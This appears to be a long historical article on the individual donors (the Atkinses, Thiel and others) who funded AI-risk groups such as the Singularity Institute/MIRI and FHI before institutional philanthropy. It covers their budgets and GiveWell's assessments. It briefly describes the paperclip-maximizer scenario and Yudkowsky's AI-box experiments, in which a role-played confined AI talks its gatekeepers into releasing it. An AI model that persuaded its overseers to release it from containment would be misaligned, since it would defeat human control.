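# Individual donors who funded AI risk organizations before institutional philanthropy

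## The organizations and the funding gap they faced

From 2000 to about 2015, a few wealthy individuals and several hundred small donors paid for a large part of the organized work on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. The best known are Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal; Jaan Tallinn, who helped build Skype; and Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX. The first were a less famous couple, Brian and Sabine Atkins. The donors' money went mainly to four organizations: the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which in 2013 became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI); the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford; the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge; and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in the Boston area.

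The sums were small for most of this time. In February 2011, staff of the Singularity Institute told Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, that it spent about $500,000 a year (Karnofsky, 2011). In January 2015 Musk pledged $10 million to FLI, about eight times what MIRI had raised in all of 2014, based on figures in Open Philanthropy's 2015 survey of the field, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that grew out of GiveWell and now calls itself Coefficient Giving, was making grants in the millions by 2017.

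### The worry

All four organizations were concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines that might one day match or outperform people at most intellectual work. The argument for alarm has two parts, one about speed and one about goals.

The argument about speed goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who proposed in 1965 that machines would become clever enough to improve themselves, that the improved machines would find further improvements, and that human intelligence would soon be far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, starts from his idea and describes the Singularity Institute's purpose as making a catastrophe caused by such an explosion less likely.

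The second part of the argument concerns what a very fast and capable machine would pursue, since it would do no harm if it reliably pursued what people want. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who ran FHI, gave the standard illustration in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Someone builds an AI to manage a factory and gives it the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. The AI turns the Earth, and then much of the universe, into paperclips. It has no malice and may have understood its makers, but it pursues exactly the goal they gave it, which was the wrong one. Bostrom and others class such an outcome as an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The Singularity Institute used the term "Friendly AI" for a very capable AI whose goals are reliably good for people.

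Open Philanthropy judged the risk worth preparing for but listed several doubts about this argument. Nobody knew when such machines would arrive. The scenario seemed to require a system that plans and acts across many domains, and narrower tools might come first and radically change the situation. Progress from below human level to above it might also be slow, as it was in chess, where programs took decades to go from rivaling the top few tens of thousands of players to beating all of them. Open Philanthropy also noted that MIRI and FHI had concentrated on loss of control and had done much less work on deliberate misuse of advanced AI by governments or others, which seemed potentially as important.

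### Four organizations

Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute on July 27, 2000, and Yudkowsky wrote most of its early work. The institute first told the tax authorities that its purpose was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. By 2013 its stated purpose was to ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact, and it listed building one only as something to do if necessary. It took the name MIRI in January of that year, then cut back public outreach in favor of mathematical research.

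Bostrom founded FHI at the University of Oxford in 2005, and it closed in 2024. Its philosophers and scientists studied large questions about the human future, including AI. In September 2013 it had the equivalent of 12 full-time employees and a budget of $1.1 million, according to Carl Shulman, a research associate there, in GiveWell's *A Conversation with Carl Shulman on September 25, 2013* (2013).

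The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn founded CSER at the University of Cambridge in 2012 to study threats that could cause human extinction, including AI. When Shulman spoke to GiveWell a year later, CSER consisted of a board and one employee, whom it shared with FHI.

FLI began in 2014 as a volunteer organization for research and outreach on existential risk, with a particular interest in human-level AI. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led it, and Tallinn was again a co-founder.

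### Why the usual payers stayed away

Government science agencies and large foundations would ordinarily fund research on the hazards of a new technology. Both tend to rely on the judgment of specialists, and most AI specialists thought it was too early to study AI's hazards.

The clearest record of their opinion comes from a panel convened in 2008 by the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main professional society. The panel of leading researchers met in California in February 2009. The chairs' report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), described overall skepticism about an intelligence explosion and about any large-scale loss of control. One subgroup wanted the profession to explain to outsiders how unlikely the radical outcomes were. The panel saw value in research on verifying how complex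 systems behave, and some members wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" so that people could study it properly. Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University, who sat on the panel, remembered an interesting meeting with few concrete results.

In slides for a talk about five years later, Bart Selman wrote that the panel had been cool to the warnings because they came from outside AI and seemed too alarmist (Selman, in *Intelligence Explosion*). By the time of the talk, he thought a good fraction of researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machine perception had begun to work, but many had not. Tom Mitchell, who chaired the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, expected no significant danger from advanced AI for perhaps 20 to 40 years, and in GiveWell's *A conversation with Tom Mitchell on February 19, 2014* (2014) he ranked it below computer viruses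 and disputes over privacy.

Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, co-author of the leading AI textbook, was the prominent exception. He attributed his colleagues' indifference largely to social causes. The topic sounded like science fiction, its early advocates usually lacked technical credentials, and researchers sometimes heard talk of danger as an attack on their field. Russell advised CSER, so he was not a neutral observer, and his account leaves out the technical objections. Dietterich, for example, saw no evidence that machine intelligence would improve itself in a runaway chain reaction. He pointed out that learning systems of the day filled up their memory and stopped. CALO, a large military-funded assistant, ran for about a week before this happened.

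Researchers who doubted the danger did not always doubt that AGI would arrive. Many AI researchers surveyed by Bostrom and his colleague Vincent Müller gave a substantial probability to machines that could do most human jobs within 10 to 40 years. A researcher could expect such machines within a working lifetime and still think there was nothing useful to do about them yet.

Russell described another obstacle to funding from the science agencies in GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014). There was no technical framework in which to pose the questions, so nothing looked like a fundable proposal. He imagined a retreat of about a dozen researchers, then a few years to publish a framework and some first results, before approaching the National Science Foundation (NSF) or DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Money from either before that was "conceivable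 but unlikely". Dietterich said in GiveWell's *A conversation with Tom Dietterich on April 28th, 2014* (2014) that funding agencies were generally less interested in safety than in making AI systems more capable. NSF had been a key funder of AI for 25 years, and he described getting it interested in safety as a long-term task.

Government agencies did fund some related work. The American military had funded research on machines that consult a human operator when a decision is hard, and the Air Force had a program on testing and verifying autonomous systems. But long-term AI risk, which the Singularity Institute had existed to study since 2000, had no government sponsor.

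Foundations were absent too. GiveWell (2014) found only a handful of organizations working on global catastrophic risks in general, with combined budgets of a few million dollars a year. FHI and MIRI were the largest, at about $1.1 million each. The Skoll Global Threats Fund made about $10 million in grants in 2011, mostly on climate change. A few months after GiveWell's count, Berger (2014) estimated in *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas* that American philanthropists spent hundreds of millions of dollars a year on climate change and tens of millions on nuclear security. He knew of no other global catastrophic risk that drew as much as $10 million.

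These estimates all come from GiveWell, a charity evaluator that was looking for neglected causes and later helped fund this one. GiveWell called its February 2014 review cursory, as it rested mainly on conversations with two people, one of them Shulman, who worked at FHI. The exact figures therefore deserve some caution, but the gap between a few million dollars and several hundred million would remain even if the estimates were well off.

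Alexander Berger, then an analyst at GiveWell, offered a general explanation and an AI-specific one for why no large foundation had stepped in. In general, the people who would gain most from averting a global catastrophe have not been born and cannot press anyone to act, and funders would struggle to tell whether their grants had reduced the risk. On AI, Berger was inclined to defer to the experts, most of whom saw no substantial danger from powerful autonomous systems. He did not dismiss the subject, because he had not seen any credible AI researcher make a rigorous public case for not worrying. Karnofsky disagreed in a note added to the same article, arguing that the stakes justified work even at a low chance of success. Four years earlier, in GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), he had regretted that many people "laugh off" the topic, but had declined to call the Singularity Institute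 a strong opportunity for donors.

Funders were waiting for researchers to take up the problem, but researchers had no grants to study it. Dietterich thought that grants would probably bring academics in. The response to FLI's 2015 call for applications for Musk's money supports him, since about 300 teams asked for nearly $100 million, although some may only have wanted a new sponsor for work they were already doing. In May 2016, Karnofsky wrote in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that he still knew of no private funder on Musk's scale and that the interested government funders were heavily constrained.

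### Individual and institutional giving

An individual donor who found the argument about AI risk convincing could write a check without persuading a panel or publishing reasons. In institutional philanthropy, professional staff compare the options across a field and give reasons for each grant.

The legal form of a gift doesn't reliably show whether the donor was an individual or an institution. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists the Thiel Foundation among MIRI's largest contributors and describes it as a private foundation funded by Peter Thiel. Thiel controls the foundation, so its gifts were his personal decisions and belong with those of the other individual donors. Open Philanthropy is harder to classify because most of its money also came from one fortune, that of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It counts as an institution because its staff chose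 the grants and argued for them in writing. When Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016, it published its reasoning and named the three employees whose opinions informed it.

Individual donors gave quickly, but relying on them left organizations vulnerable if one stopped giving. The Singularity Institute took in $500,000 to $700,000 in the year before Karnofsky's interview, and $250,000 of that came from Thiel. Without him, the institute would have lost between a third and a half of its income.

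Donors can give general support, which the recipient may spend as it sees fit, or restrict a gift to a particular project or post. According to Shulman, FHI won academic grants reliably enough to survive, but the grants often steered its research away from its own agenda and toward the funders' interests, and staff lost time to repeated applications. He thought FHI could do more useful work with more unrestricted money.

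### How an American charity takes and reports money

The Singularity Institute was a public charity under American tax law, so it paid no income tax on gifts, and donors could deduct them from their taxable income. It began accepting donations in April 2001, once it had its tax exemption.

To remain a public charity, an organization normally has to show that about a third of its support comes from the public. Under the usual test, one person's gifts count toward that third only up to two percent of total support, whether the person gives directly or through a private foundation. A charity that depends on two or three rich donors therefore has a legal reason as well as a financial one to look for small donors.

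Public charities report their income, spending, officers' pay and stated purpose to the Internal Revenue Service each year on Form 990, or on a shorter version if they are small. Anyone may read the forms, though charities may remove donors' names from the public copies. These forms are the best continuous record of the Singularity Institute's money. *SIAI* (2011), written by a prospective donor with no ties to the institute, examines eight years of them. It reports the donors and amounts of several large gifts, Yudkowsky's salary, and a theft of $118,803 in 2009. It also identifies mistakes in the forms, including that the institute opened its 2006 accounts with $70,179 less than it should have had at the end of 2005, apparently because it had left some program costs out of one part of the earlier form.

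Outside checks on the accounts came late. MIRI has posted an independent accountant's review for each year from 2012 to 2015 and a stricter full audit for each year since. FHI and CSER, as parts of British universities, filed no Form 990, so their private gifts are harder to trace. Even for the Singularity Institute, the 2011 examination covers only 2002 to 2009, and its author had no figures for 2000 or 2001.

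## 2000–2004: Brian and Sabine Atkins pay for the Singularity Institute

Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur, met Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Extropian mailing list, an email forum for people who hoped that technology would greatly extend human lives and abilities. Both had taken part in it for several years when they founded the Singularity Institute with Sabine Atkins in July 2000. Yudkowsky was 20 and had no degree. In *Introducing another Atkins* (2000), Sabine described herself as a 30-year-old foreign-language correspondent from Bavaria who was switching to web development and system administration. She had followed the list since late 1998, mostly without posting, and had met Brian there. She moved to the United States the month the institute was founded and became one of its directors.

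The institute was a Georgia nonprofit and operated from the Atlanta area until it moved to California in February 2005. For its first eight months, before it took public donations, the Atkinses were probably its only significant source of money. In *SingInst receives tax-exempt status!*, Yudkowsky (2001) told the mailing list on April 8 that supporters could now give by check or PayPal.

### The first plan

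Yudkowsky wrote *The Plan to Singularity* (1999) before the institute was founded. It was an attempt to list the technologies, effort and resources needed to reach the Singularity, by which he and the institute meant the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence. It included a proposal for an institution to do the work and the idea of starting an AI industry. Soon after the founding, he marked large parts of the document obsolete. He now thought starting an industry might be unnecessary, and the institute did not plan to develop its AI as open-source software.

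He expected the institute to build the machine itself. In September 2000 Natasha Vita-More, another list member, asked whether it meant to study the coming Singularity and ways of dealing with it, or to "exercise a belief system". Yudkowsky replied, "Neither. We're here to build the superintelligence." He added that his analysis showed this was significantly more promising than any other course, and that time was valuable. Brian Atkins quoted the exchange in *Re: Simplify! A modest proposal* (2000) without expressing disagreement, adding only that someone else was already handling the "other stuff", such as conferences and tracking the spread of the idea.

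Some people on the list thought of the Singularity as a charitable cause that could be compared with others. In an October 2000 thread that Brian Atkins joined, one member calculated that if the Extropy Institute's existence brought the Singularity forward by four days, giving it ten dollars was equivalent to saving six lives. The member doubted that the Red Cross could match that. The member presumably assumed that a superintelligence would end most deaths, so that each day of delay meant another day of deaths. Another member, signing as Samantha, objected that it was not at all clear that the Singularity would be good on balance, and that it might destroy billions of lives.

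### What the Atkinses paid for

Their main expense was Yudkowsky's research fellowship. When it ended, he described its terms in *Finding new support for SIAI Research Fellowship* (Yudkowsky, 2002). He received $24,000 a year and rent-free living space on property the Atkinses owned. He guessed that a new funder would have to pay about $32,000 a year to match this, which puts the housing at roughly $8,000 a year. If the fellowship ran on these terms from August 2000 through October 2002, it cost the Atkinses about $54,000 in cash, or $72,000 with the housing.

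The couple may well have given more than that, since they may also have paid for the institute's other costs, such as its website and legal filings. MIRI's public donor lists don't settle the matter. As one would expect for gifts on this scale, the Atkinses are not on its list of largest contributors, which starts at $500,000. They are also not on its fuller list of donors of $5,000 or more, but that list names only people who wished to be acknowledged, so their absence doesn't show that they gave less.

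The institute took in less than $100,000 a year in 2000, 2002, 2003 and 2004. For those years it filed the short Form 990-EZ, which a charity could then use only if its receipts were below that amount. All the research grants it paid in 2002, 2003 and 2004 went to Yudkowsky, according to *SIAI*, the 2011 examination of its returns.

A budget of this size paid for one person's time, and Yudkowsky spent most of it writing. He released the first full version of *Creating Friendly AI* in June 2001 and a draft of *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, his theory of how to build a mind, in April 2002. In 2003 he released a popular explanation of Bayesian reasoning, the mathematics of updating beliefs on evidence.

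The institute's one software project in these years was Flare, a programming language meant to help with eventually building an AI. The institute launched it in July 2001 under a developer named Dmitriy Myshkin and cancelled it in 2003. *Singularity Institute* (2011), a reposted encyclopedia article, describes Flare as "annotative", roughly meaning that programmers could attach extra information to any part of a program for other parts to read. The article attributes the cancellation to the growing priority of Friendly AI, which is plausible, although it also came soon after the Atkinses stopped paying. It is unclear whether Myshkin was paid or what the project cost.

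The institute's view of how to build AI made its lack of money a serious problem. In a July 2001 message, *Re: question for the singularity institute people*, Yudkowsky gave three reasons why open-source development was wrong for general AI. Open source works best when people already understand what they are building. An open-source project is hard to start without running code that does something interesting, and a general intelligence might need a great deal of code before it did anything at all. Open source also suits a loose, scattered team, while an AI would need a tightly knit one, especially at the beginning. Internet volunteers were therefore unsuitable, and the institute could not afford to hire the people it needed.

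### The turn to Friendly AI

Within a year of the founding, safety had become a large part of Yudkowsky's work. Explaining this decades later, he said he had at first assumed that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out what was right and do it. But Brian Atkins was paying for the project, and Yudkowsky felt he owed him a fallback plan in case the assumption was wrong. Working on the plan, he said, led him to see that it was wrong and that such a machine could be extremely dangerous.

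This is one man's memory of his own motives, but the dates fit reasonably well. Safety played no part in his answer to Vita-More in September 2000. Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status* carried his announcement in April 2001. By then, "goal architectures for benevolence" were one of the institute's three subjects of study, and it was starting to promote Friendly AI to other AI projects. He released a draft of *Creating Friendly AI* ten days after the institute received its exemption. The Atkinses paid his salary throughout this period.

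The word "Friendly" in the institute's tax return for 2000 probably dates from 2001, because a charity files its return after the year has ended, so it doesn't show that the concern began earlier. In its current history, MIRI describes its original goal as accelerating progress towards smarter-than-human AI, which is closer to what Yudkowsky was telling the list in 2000.

The evidence for why Yudkowsky's thinking changed is much weaker than the evidence for when it changed. His appeal of November 2002 would have been a natural place to thank the Atkinses for prompting the work on Friendly AI, but he mentioned only their money and housing. His thinking may also have changed because people kept asking about safety. Samantha raised the danger in October 2000. In November a member called Spike pointed out that advocates of nanotechnology always discussed safeguards when they spoke in public,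 and asked what the institute's equivalent was and whether it would have an off switch. Spike's question is preserved in Brian Atkins's reply, *Re: Humor: helping Eliezer to fulfill his full potential*, so Atkins was himself answering questions about safety in the months when Yudkowsky's thinking changed. That is compatible with Yudkowsky's story, since he might have felt obliged to give an answer to a patron whom others were pressing. But it suggests that this sense of obligation was at most one of several influences.

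Yudkowsky's views changed more gradually than the later account may suggest. In April 2001 he still described the institute's long-term purpose as designing, developing and teaching the "seed AI" that would become the first AI to surpass human beings. A seed AI is one that can rewrite and improve itself. Friendliness was a design requirement but not yet a reason to hold back from building. Timelines dates his realization that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality to between 2000 and 2003. In his first two "AI box" experiments, in March and July 2002, he played an AI confined to a computer and persuaded both human gatekeepers to release it.

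The clearest change of policy appears in the institute's first bulletin, *The SIAI Voice by the Singularity Institute*. Tyler Emerson (2004), the new executive director, wrote that the institute would not start any project with a major potential for existential risk until it had proof that the result would be good for all of humanity. The institute also told readers that it still wanted to accelerate the Singularity while protecting it, and that its central aim was still to build the first artificial general intelligence.

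Yudkowsky seems to have added a safety requirement within months and developed his view of the danger over several years. If his account of the cause is even partly right, the most important result of the Atkinses' money, which they gave to build a superintelligence, was the early theory of why building one might be a bad idea.

### After the Atkinses stopped paying

On November 7, 2002, Yudkowsky passed on an announcement from Brian Atkins that he and Sabine could no longer fund the institute because of a long series of personal financial problems. The loss of their support ended the salary of the institute's researcher. The couple would stay on the board, and Atkins stressed that they still thought the institute well worth helping.

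Another major donor, whom Yudkowsky did not name, gave enough for four more months. After that, Yudkowsky planned to live on his savings while he looked for a sponsor, and then to find a job that left him some energy for the work. He said he would count having to take such a job as a failure.

Donations were still building up in the institute's main fund, but because Yudkowsky was both a director and its research fellow, the institute would pay him only from gifts that donors had specifically released for the fellowship. The policy, which he noted was not legally required, protected donors against a director paying himself out of their gifts. It also meant that the institute could accumulate savings while its main activity had no funding, and it ran a surplus in each year from 2002 to 2004.

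He expected little from the large foundations. Most, he wrote, had interests too narrow for a project that fitted no category, took many months to decide, and were run by committees "whose members are afraid of looking foolish to each other". He asked readers instead for small private foundations whose one or two founders could make quick personal decisions, and thought individuals were the most likely source of funding. The passage is a fair description of the donors who supported the field for the next decade, beginning with Peter Thiel in the winter of 2005–2006.

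Hal Finney, a programmer and cryptographer, thought Yudkowsky himself was part of the funding problem. In *Re: Finding new support for SIAI Research Fellowship* (2002), he urged Yudkowsky to list his accomplishments of the past year or two, compare them with his earlier goals, and set new goals for the next 12 to 24 months, because potential funders would want to see this. He also advised Yudkowsky to get a degree, in a passage quoted in Yudkowsky's *The nature of academia* (2002). Finney wrote with regret that credentials often mattered more than the quality of ideas, and acknowledged that Yudkowsky had rejected this advice before. His first suggestion would have taken little effort, and it anticipated the questions GiveWell asked the institute years later.

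In April 2003 Yudkowsky told supporters that the institute needed an executive director and "extremely bright programmers". He hoped to attract the programmers by writing a book about rationality. Emerson became executive director in March 2004, and Michael Anissimov, who had volunteered for two years, became advocacy director in April.

Emerson's bulletin of May 2004 is the most detailed surviving record of the institute's income in this period. In March and April, Edwin Evans gave $7,000 and Mikko Rauhala $1,200. Two other people gave $200 each, and five gave between $10 and $150 a month. If the monthly donors paid in both months, the total was about $9,200, and Evans accounted for three quarters of it. The institute had replaced one benefactor with a wider group of supporters but still relied heavily on one person. Evans kept giving, and MIRI now counts him among its largest contributors.

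The institute was also looking for major donors to match up to $10,000 in gifts towards what it called a "subsistence salary" for Yudkowsky. A fully matched drive would have raised $20,000, which was less than the Atkinses had paid him in cash and would not have included the free housing. The institute had found one sponsor, for $2,000, and would not open the 90-day drive until it had the rest.

Volunteers did much of the other work. The institute had appointed a volunteer coordinator, Christian Rovner, in September 2002, and by 2004 volunteers were meeting in an online chat room every Sunday. Emerson thanked nine of them by name for the progress made in March and April. One of the nine, Michael Roy Ames, set up a Canadian branch that year so that Canadians could get tax relief on their gifts. The institute had to appeal for designers, writers and promoters for a website about Isaac Asimov's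 laws of robotics, timed for the release of the film *I, Robot* that July.

The AI project had not started. Emerson reported that the development team had two confirmed members, one of them Yudkowsky, and that the design framework was close to completion, but much work remained on the theory of Friendliness. The institute had chosen AI over other routes to greater intelligence, such as connecting brains to computers, partly because it thought a small organization could do more in AI and would need fewer resources to begin. It ended 2004 with about $32,450, enough to pay Yudkowsky's old fellowship for 16 months.

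## 2005–2010: Peter Thiel's money and the Singularity Summit

Thiel met Yudkowsky in 2005 at a dinner held by the Foresight Institute, a California nonprofit that promotes nanotechnology. The journalist Keach Hagey describes the meeting in *The Optimist* (2025), her biography of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, and WIRED published an excerpt that covers it. The Singularity Institute had moved to the San Francisco Bay Area that February, which put it close to people who had made fortunes in technology.

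Thiel had made tens of millions of dollars when eBay bought PayPal in 2002. He ran a hedge fund, Clarium, and had been the first outside investor in Facebook. He was close to the kind of patron Yudkowsky had hoped for in 2002.

### Thiel's gifts

Thiel first gave to the institute by matching other people's donations dollar for dollar, up to $100,000, from December 20, 2005 to February 19, 2006. According to Timelines, others donated enough to claim the full match. This brought the total to $200,000, about eight times the yearly cash pay from Yudkowsky's old fellowship. The institute planned to spend the money on staff, a research fellow and a conference at Stanford, according to the encyclopedia article *Singularity Institute*. On February 13, Thiel joined its board of advisors, which, unlike the board of directors, did not control the institute's money.

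Thiel's share of the second drive, a $400,000 matching challenge in 2007, is less clear, but he almost certainly promised about half. Fight Aging!'s *A Little Friendly Cooperative Competition*, a post on a blog about extending human life, quotes a supporter who pledged $200,000, plus $50,000 more if donors matched half of the challenge in the first 45 days. The post doesn't name the speaker, but it has just named Thiel as the funder. In the same announcement, the institute thanked its "matching fund donors", in the plural. Boing Boing's *Singularity Institute raising money for "stable self-improving systems"* (2007), published that May, described the challenge as "backed by" Thiel, which a reader could easily take to mean that he had put up the whole sum.

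Thiel seems to have paid less than he pledged. *SIAI—An Examination*, the 2011 study of the institute's tax returns, lists $125,000 from him for 2007. The most likely reason is that the matching challenge fell short, since a matching donor pays only as much as other people give. One supporter later remembered that the drive had not reached halfway, and another that it had raised about $270,000. Either way, Thiel would have owed less than $200,000. He may also have paid some of the money in 2008. Thiel, Robert Zahra ($123,000) and Brian Cartmell ($75,000) together gave most of the institute's donations in 2007.

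The institute was never Thiel's main cause. In September 2006 he announced $3.5 million for anti-aging research through the Methuselah Foundation's prize program, and in April 2008 he pledged $500,000 to the Seasteading Institute, which wanted to found self-governing communities on the ocean. The Fight Aging! post, written by a Methuselah supporter, called the Singularity Institute the foundation's closest thing to a friendly competitor, because the two shared major donors and volunteers and sought support from many of the same people.

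In late 2010 Thiel invited several of these groups to present to potential donors in San Francisco. Xconomy's *Peter Thiel Challenges Silicon Valley's Wealthy to Back "Breakthrough" Philanthropic Causes* reports that eight organizations, including the Singularity Institute, each had about five minutes to address a couple of hundred wealthy guests. Thiel's foundation would match each guest's gifts until New Year's Day, up to $1,000 per organization, so with 200 guests each group could have received at most about $200,000 from the match. Thiel conceded that the eight might sound "really weird and really strange", but argued that anything done for the first time probably would.

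In February 2011 the institute's staff put Thiel's giving over the previous year at $250,000. It is unclear whether this included money from the matching offer.

MIRI's *Top Contributors* list, last updated in April 2026, credits the Thiel Foundation with $1,627,000, within $5,000 of Jaan Tallinn's personal total. The gifts with known dates are $100,000 in 2005–06, $125,000 in 2007 and $250,000 in 2010–11, which add up to $475,000, or 29 percent of the total. The rest must have come in 2008 and 2009, or between 2011 and 2015, the year Thiel stopped giving; he later turned against the field. At $250,000 a year, the undated remainder would take less than five years, so the total is consistent with steady giving at the 2010 level. For its recent contributors, MIRI also counts matching funds that their gifts attracted. If it did the same for Thiel, he gave somewhat less than the listed total.

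The foundation's tax returns go back to 2005, but the figures that ProPublica's *The Thiel Foundation* extracts from them begin only in 2011 and don't break the grants down by recipient. The foundation paid out $5.7 million for charitable purposes in 2011, so a gift of $250,000 would have been about 4 percent of that year's total. It spent far more than it took in and ended the year with no reserves, owing about $700,000 more than it had in assets. In 2012 it received $35.1 million in contributions, presumably almost all from Thiel. Its grants therefore depended on Thiel continuing to put money in, much as personal donations would have.

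### The budget in early 2011

The fullest account of the institute's costs comes from Karnofsky's February 2011 interview with Jasen Murray, who ran its visiting fellows program, and other staff. The figures they gave were rough. The table shows the fellows program's $15,000 a month as a yearly sum, and the last item is the total minus the others.

| Item | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, research fellow | $80,000 |
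| Michael Vassar, president | $60,000 |
| Amy Willey, chief operating officer | $50,000 |
| Anna Salamon, research fellow | $36,000 |
| Visiting fellows program | $180,000 |
| Everything else | about $94,000 |
| **Total** | **about $500,000** |

The total probably leaves out most of the cost of the institute's annual conference, the Singularity Summit, which by then earned slightly more than it cost. Yudkowsky's salary was two and a half times what he had thought anyone replacing the Atkinses would need to spend on him in 2002. It was still modest for the Bay Area, and *SIAI—An Examination* estimated that he could have earned a fair amount more as a software developer.

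Thiel's $250,000 was 36 to 50 percent of the previous year's income. Without it, the institute would have had $250,000 to $450,000 to cover $500,000 of spending. At the low end, it could have paid its four salaries and almost nothing else. Its savings would not have lasted long, since by the end of 2009 they covered less than one year's costs.

The institute had been through this in 2002, when the Atkinses stopped paying, but now it had employees, some kind of lease for the fellows' housing and a yearly conference to organize. Thiel's share also caused a legal difficulty, and in the winter of 2010–11 the institute told supporters that it was running short of the public support a charity has to show.

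There is no sign that Thiel steered the research, and he had no vote. By the spring of 2011, however, the board of directors consisted of two paid staff members, Vassar and Yudkowsky, and three major recent donors, so it was not well placed to question either the staff or the donors.

The institute also relied on Thiel for its reputation. When Karnofsky remarked that few impressive people explicitly endorsed the institute, the staff offered Thiel and Tallinn as the biggest names. Yudkowsky later complained that the institute had done things critics asked for, such as writing code and appointing an academic as director of research, and that nothing had changed. He thought association with famous people did seem to raise its credibility, and cited Thiel's funding and Ray Kurzweil's seat on the board. Without Thiel, the institute would have lost one of its few well-known supporters and a large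 part of its budget.

By its own account, the institute was not held back mainly by money at this point. The staff told Karnofsky that they had no immediate plans for using substantially more money, though they liked to keep a slight surplus so that they could hire a promising person who turned up. They said a project to build a Friendly AI might cost several million dollars a year, but they did not yet have the groundwork or the team. Karnofsky was not persuaded that they had the right team or approach.

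### The Singularity Summit

The institute held the first Singularity Summit at Stanford on May 13, 2006, three months after Thiel's first match closed. Thiel and Kurzweil, the inventor whose books had popularized the idea of the Singularity, helped set it up. Annual summits followed in San Francisco in 2007, San Jose in 2008, New York in 2009, and San Francisco in 2010.

The Summit was meant to draw a large audience. Emerson (2007), in *The Singularity Summit 2007, September 8th-9th, San Francisco, CA*, invited people to two days on "Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Humanity" for $50, and said that such an event would normally cost hundreds. The institute's return for that year put the cost at $101,577, so the Summit would have needed about 2,000 paying guests to break even. Donors presumably covered part of the bill. *SIAI—An Examination* dates the first registration fees to 2008,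 but Emerson's invitation and the Summit income on the 2007 return place them a year earlier. By 2010, fees and sponsorship brought in more than the event cost.

The Summit drew considerable attention for an event run by so small an organization. *Time*, the *Guardian*, *Popular Science* and *Popular Mechanics* all wrote about it or its subject, and many people watched recordings online. In a June 2010 post on the GiveWell blog, Karnofsky doubted that the institute was a good use of a donor's money, but he also said he would attend that year's Summit and encouraged others to do so.

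It is unclear how much of this attention went to AI risk, because the Summit covered emerging technologies in general and many of its speakers had little to do with the institute's argument. The New Atlantis reported that at the 2009 meeting, Vassar moderated a panel "on no particular topic" with Yudkowsky, Thiel and Aubrey de Grey, an advocate of anti-aging research. Thiel told the audience that he had wanted to be an entrepreneur since he was young, and that once he learned about the Singularity it was natural to get on board and "save the world". Karnofsky told the institute's staff that many impressive people had loose ties to them from speaking at the Summit, but that few endorsed their mission or their ability to carry it out.

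Joshua Fox, a long-standing supporter, thought the Summit had always been off-topic for the institute and praised the decision to sell it to Singularity University, a separate organization that runs courses on new technology, in December 2012. The Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), which announced the sale, described the previous 12 years as largely movement-building, through the Summit and other programs, that had been necessary to gather supporters and possible researchers. Both views can be right, because a broad conference was a poor way to explain Friendly AI but a fairly good way to meet people with money or talent, as the events of August 2010 showed.

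### Essays, fellows and software

Yudkowsky's salary supported the writing for which he became best known, a long series of essays on how people reason badly and how they might reason better. He published these essays, known as the Sequences, on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog the economist Robin Hanson started in November 2006. In February 2009 Yudkowsky used them as the starting material for a new community website, LessWrong, and the series was complete by April.

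Yudkowsky's essays grew out of his 2003 plan to attract programmers with a book about rationality, and in 2011 he was still turning them into two books. Few programmers for an AI project had appeared by then, but the essays did bring in other recruits, and many of the institute's visiting fellows first came across it through LessWrong. Donors who wanted research on Friendly AI had reason to be disappointed with these years, since Yudkowsky spent so much of his time on general reasoning, but those who thought the field lacked people had less reason to complain.

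Academics also seemed to have begun noticing the institute's ideas. The third edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, Russell's textbook with Peter Norvig, came out in December 2009 and was the first to mention Friendly AI and cite Yudkowsky.

The visiting fellows program began in 2009, a year after the institute first took summer interns. Anna Salamon's *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis* offered room and board, and airfare for those who needed it, but no other stipend. By 2011 three people on the program, including Murray, also received $1,500 a month. The fellows, mostly students, wrote papers and talks alongside the staff. For example, Carl Shulman presented work on arms control and intelligence explosions at a European conference on computing and philosophy in July 2009, and Peter de Blanc wrote a mathematical paper on whether a certain kind of idealized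 AI could calculate the value of its options.

Karnofsky was unimpressed that the institute's publications were in philosophy, which he thought was of questionable relevance. Murray defended the program on other grounds, saying it had brought interesting people to the institute for a few months at a time and had almost paid for itself in donations. The program was therefore partly a fundraising activity. The institute ended it in March 2011 and planned to follow it that summer with a "Rationality Bootcamp".

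Paying for software development was the institute's oddest use of the money, given its history. In 2007 Emerson brought in Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who ran a company called Novamente, as director of research. The next year the institute and Novamente founded OpenCog, an open-source project to build AGI. Novamente donated code and designs it had developed since 2001. OpenCog's *The Open Cognition Project* names the institute as a founding sponsor and a major source of funds. From January 2008 the institute paid for a full-time systems engineer, Gustavo Gama, and a part-time AI developer, Joel Pitt. Google paid for eleven students to write code for the project that summer.

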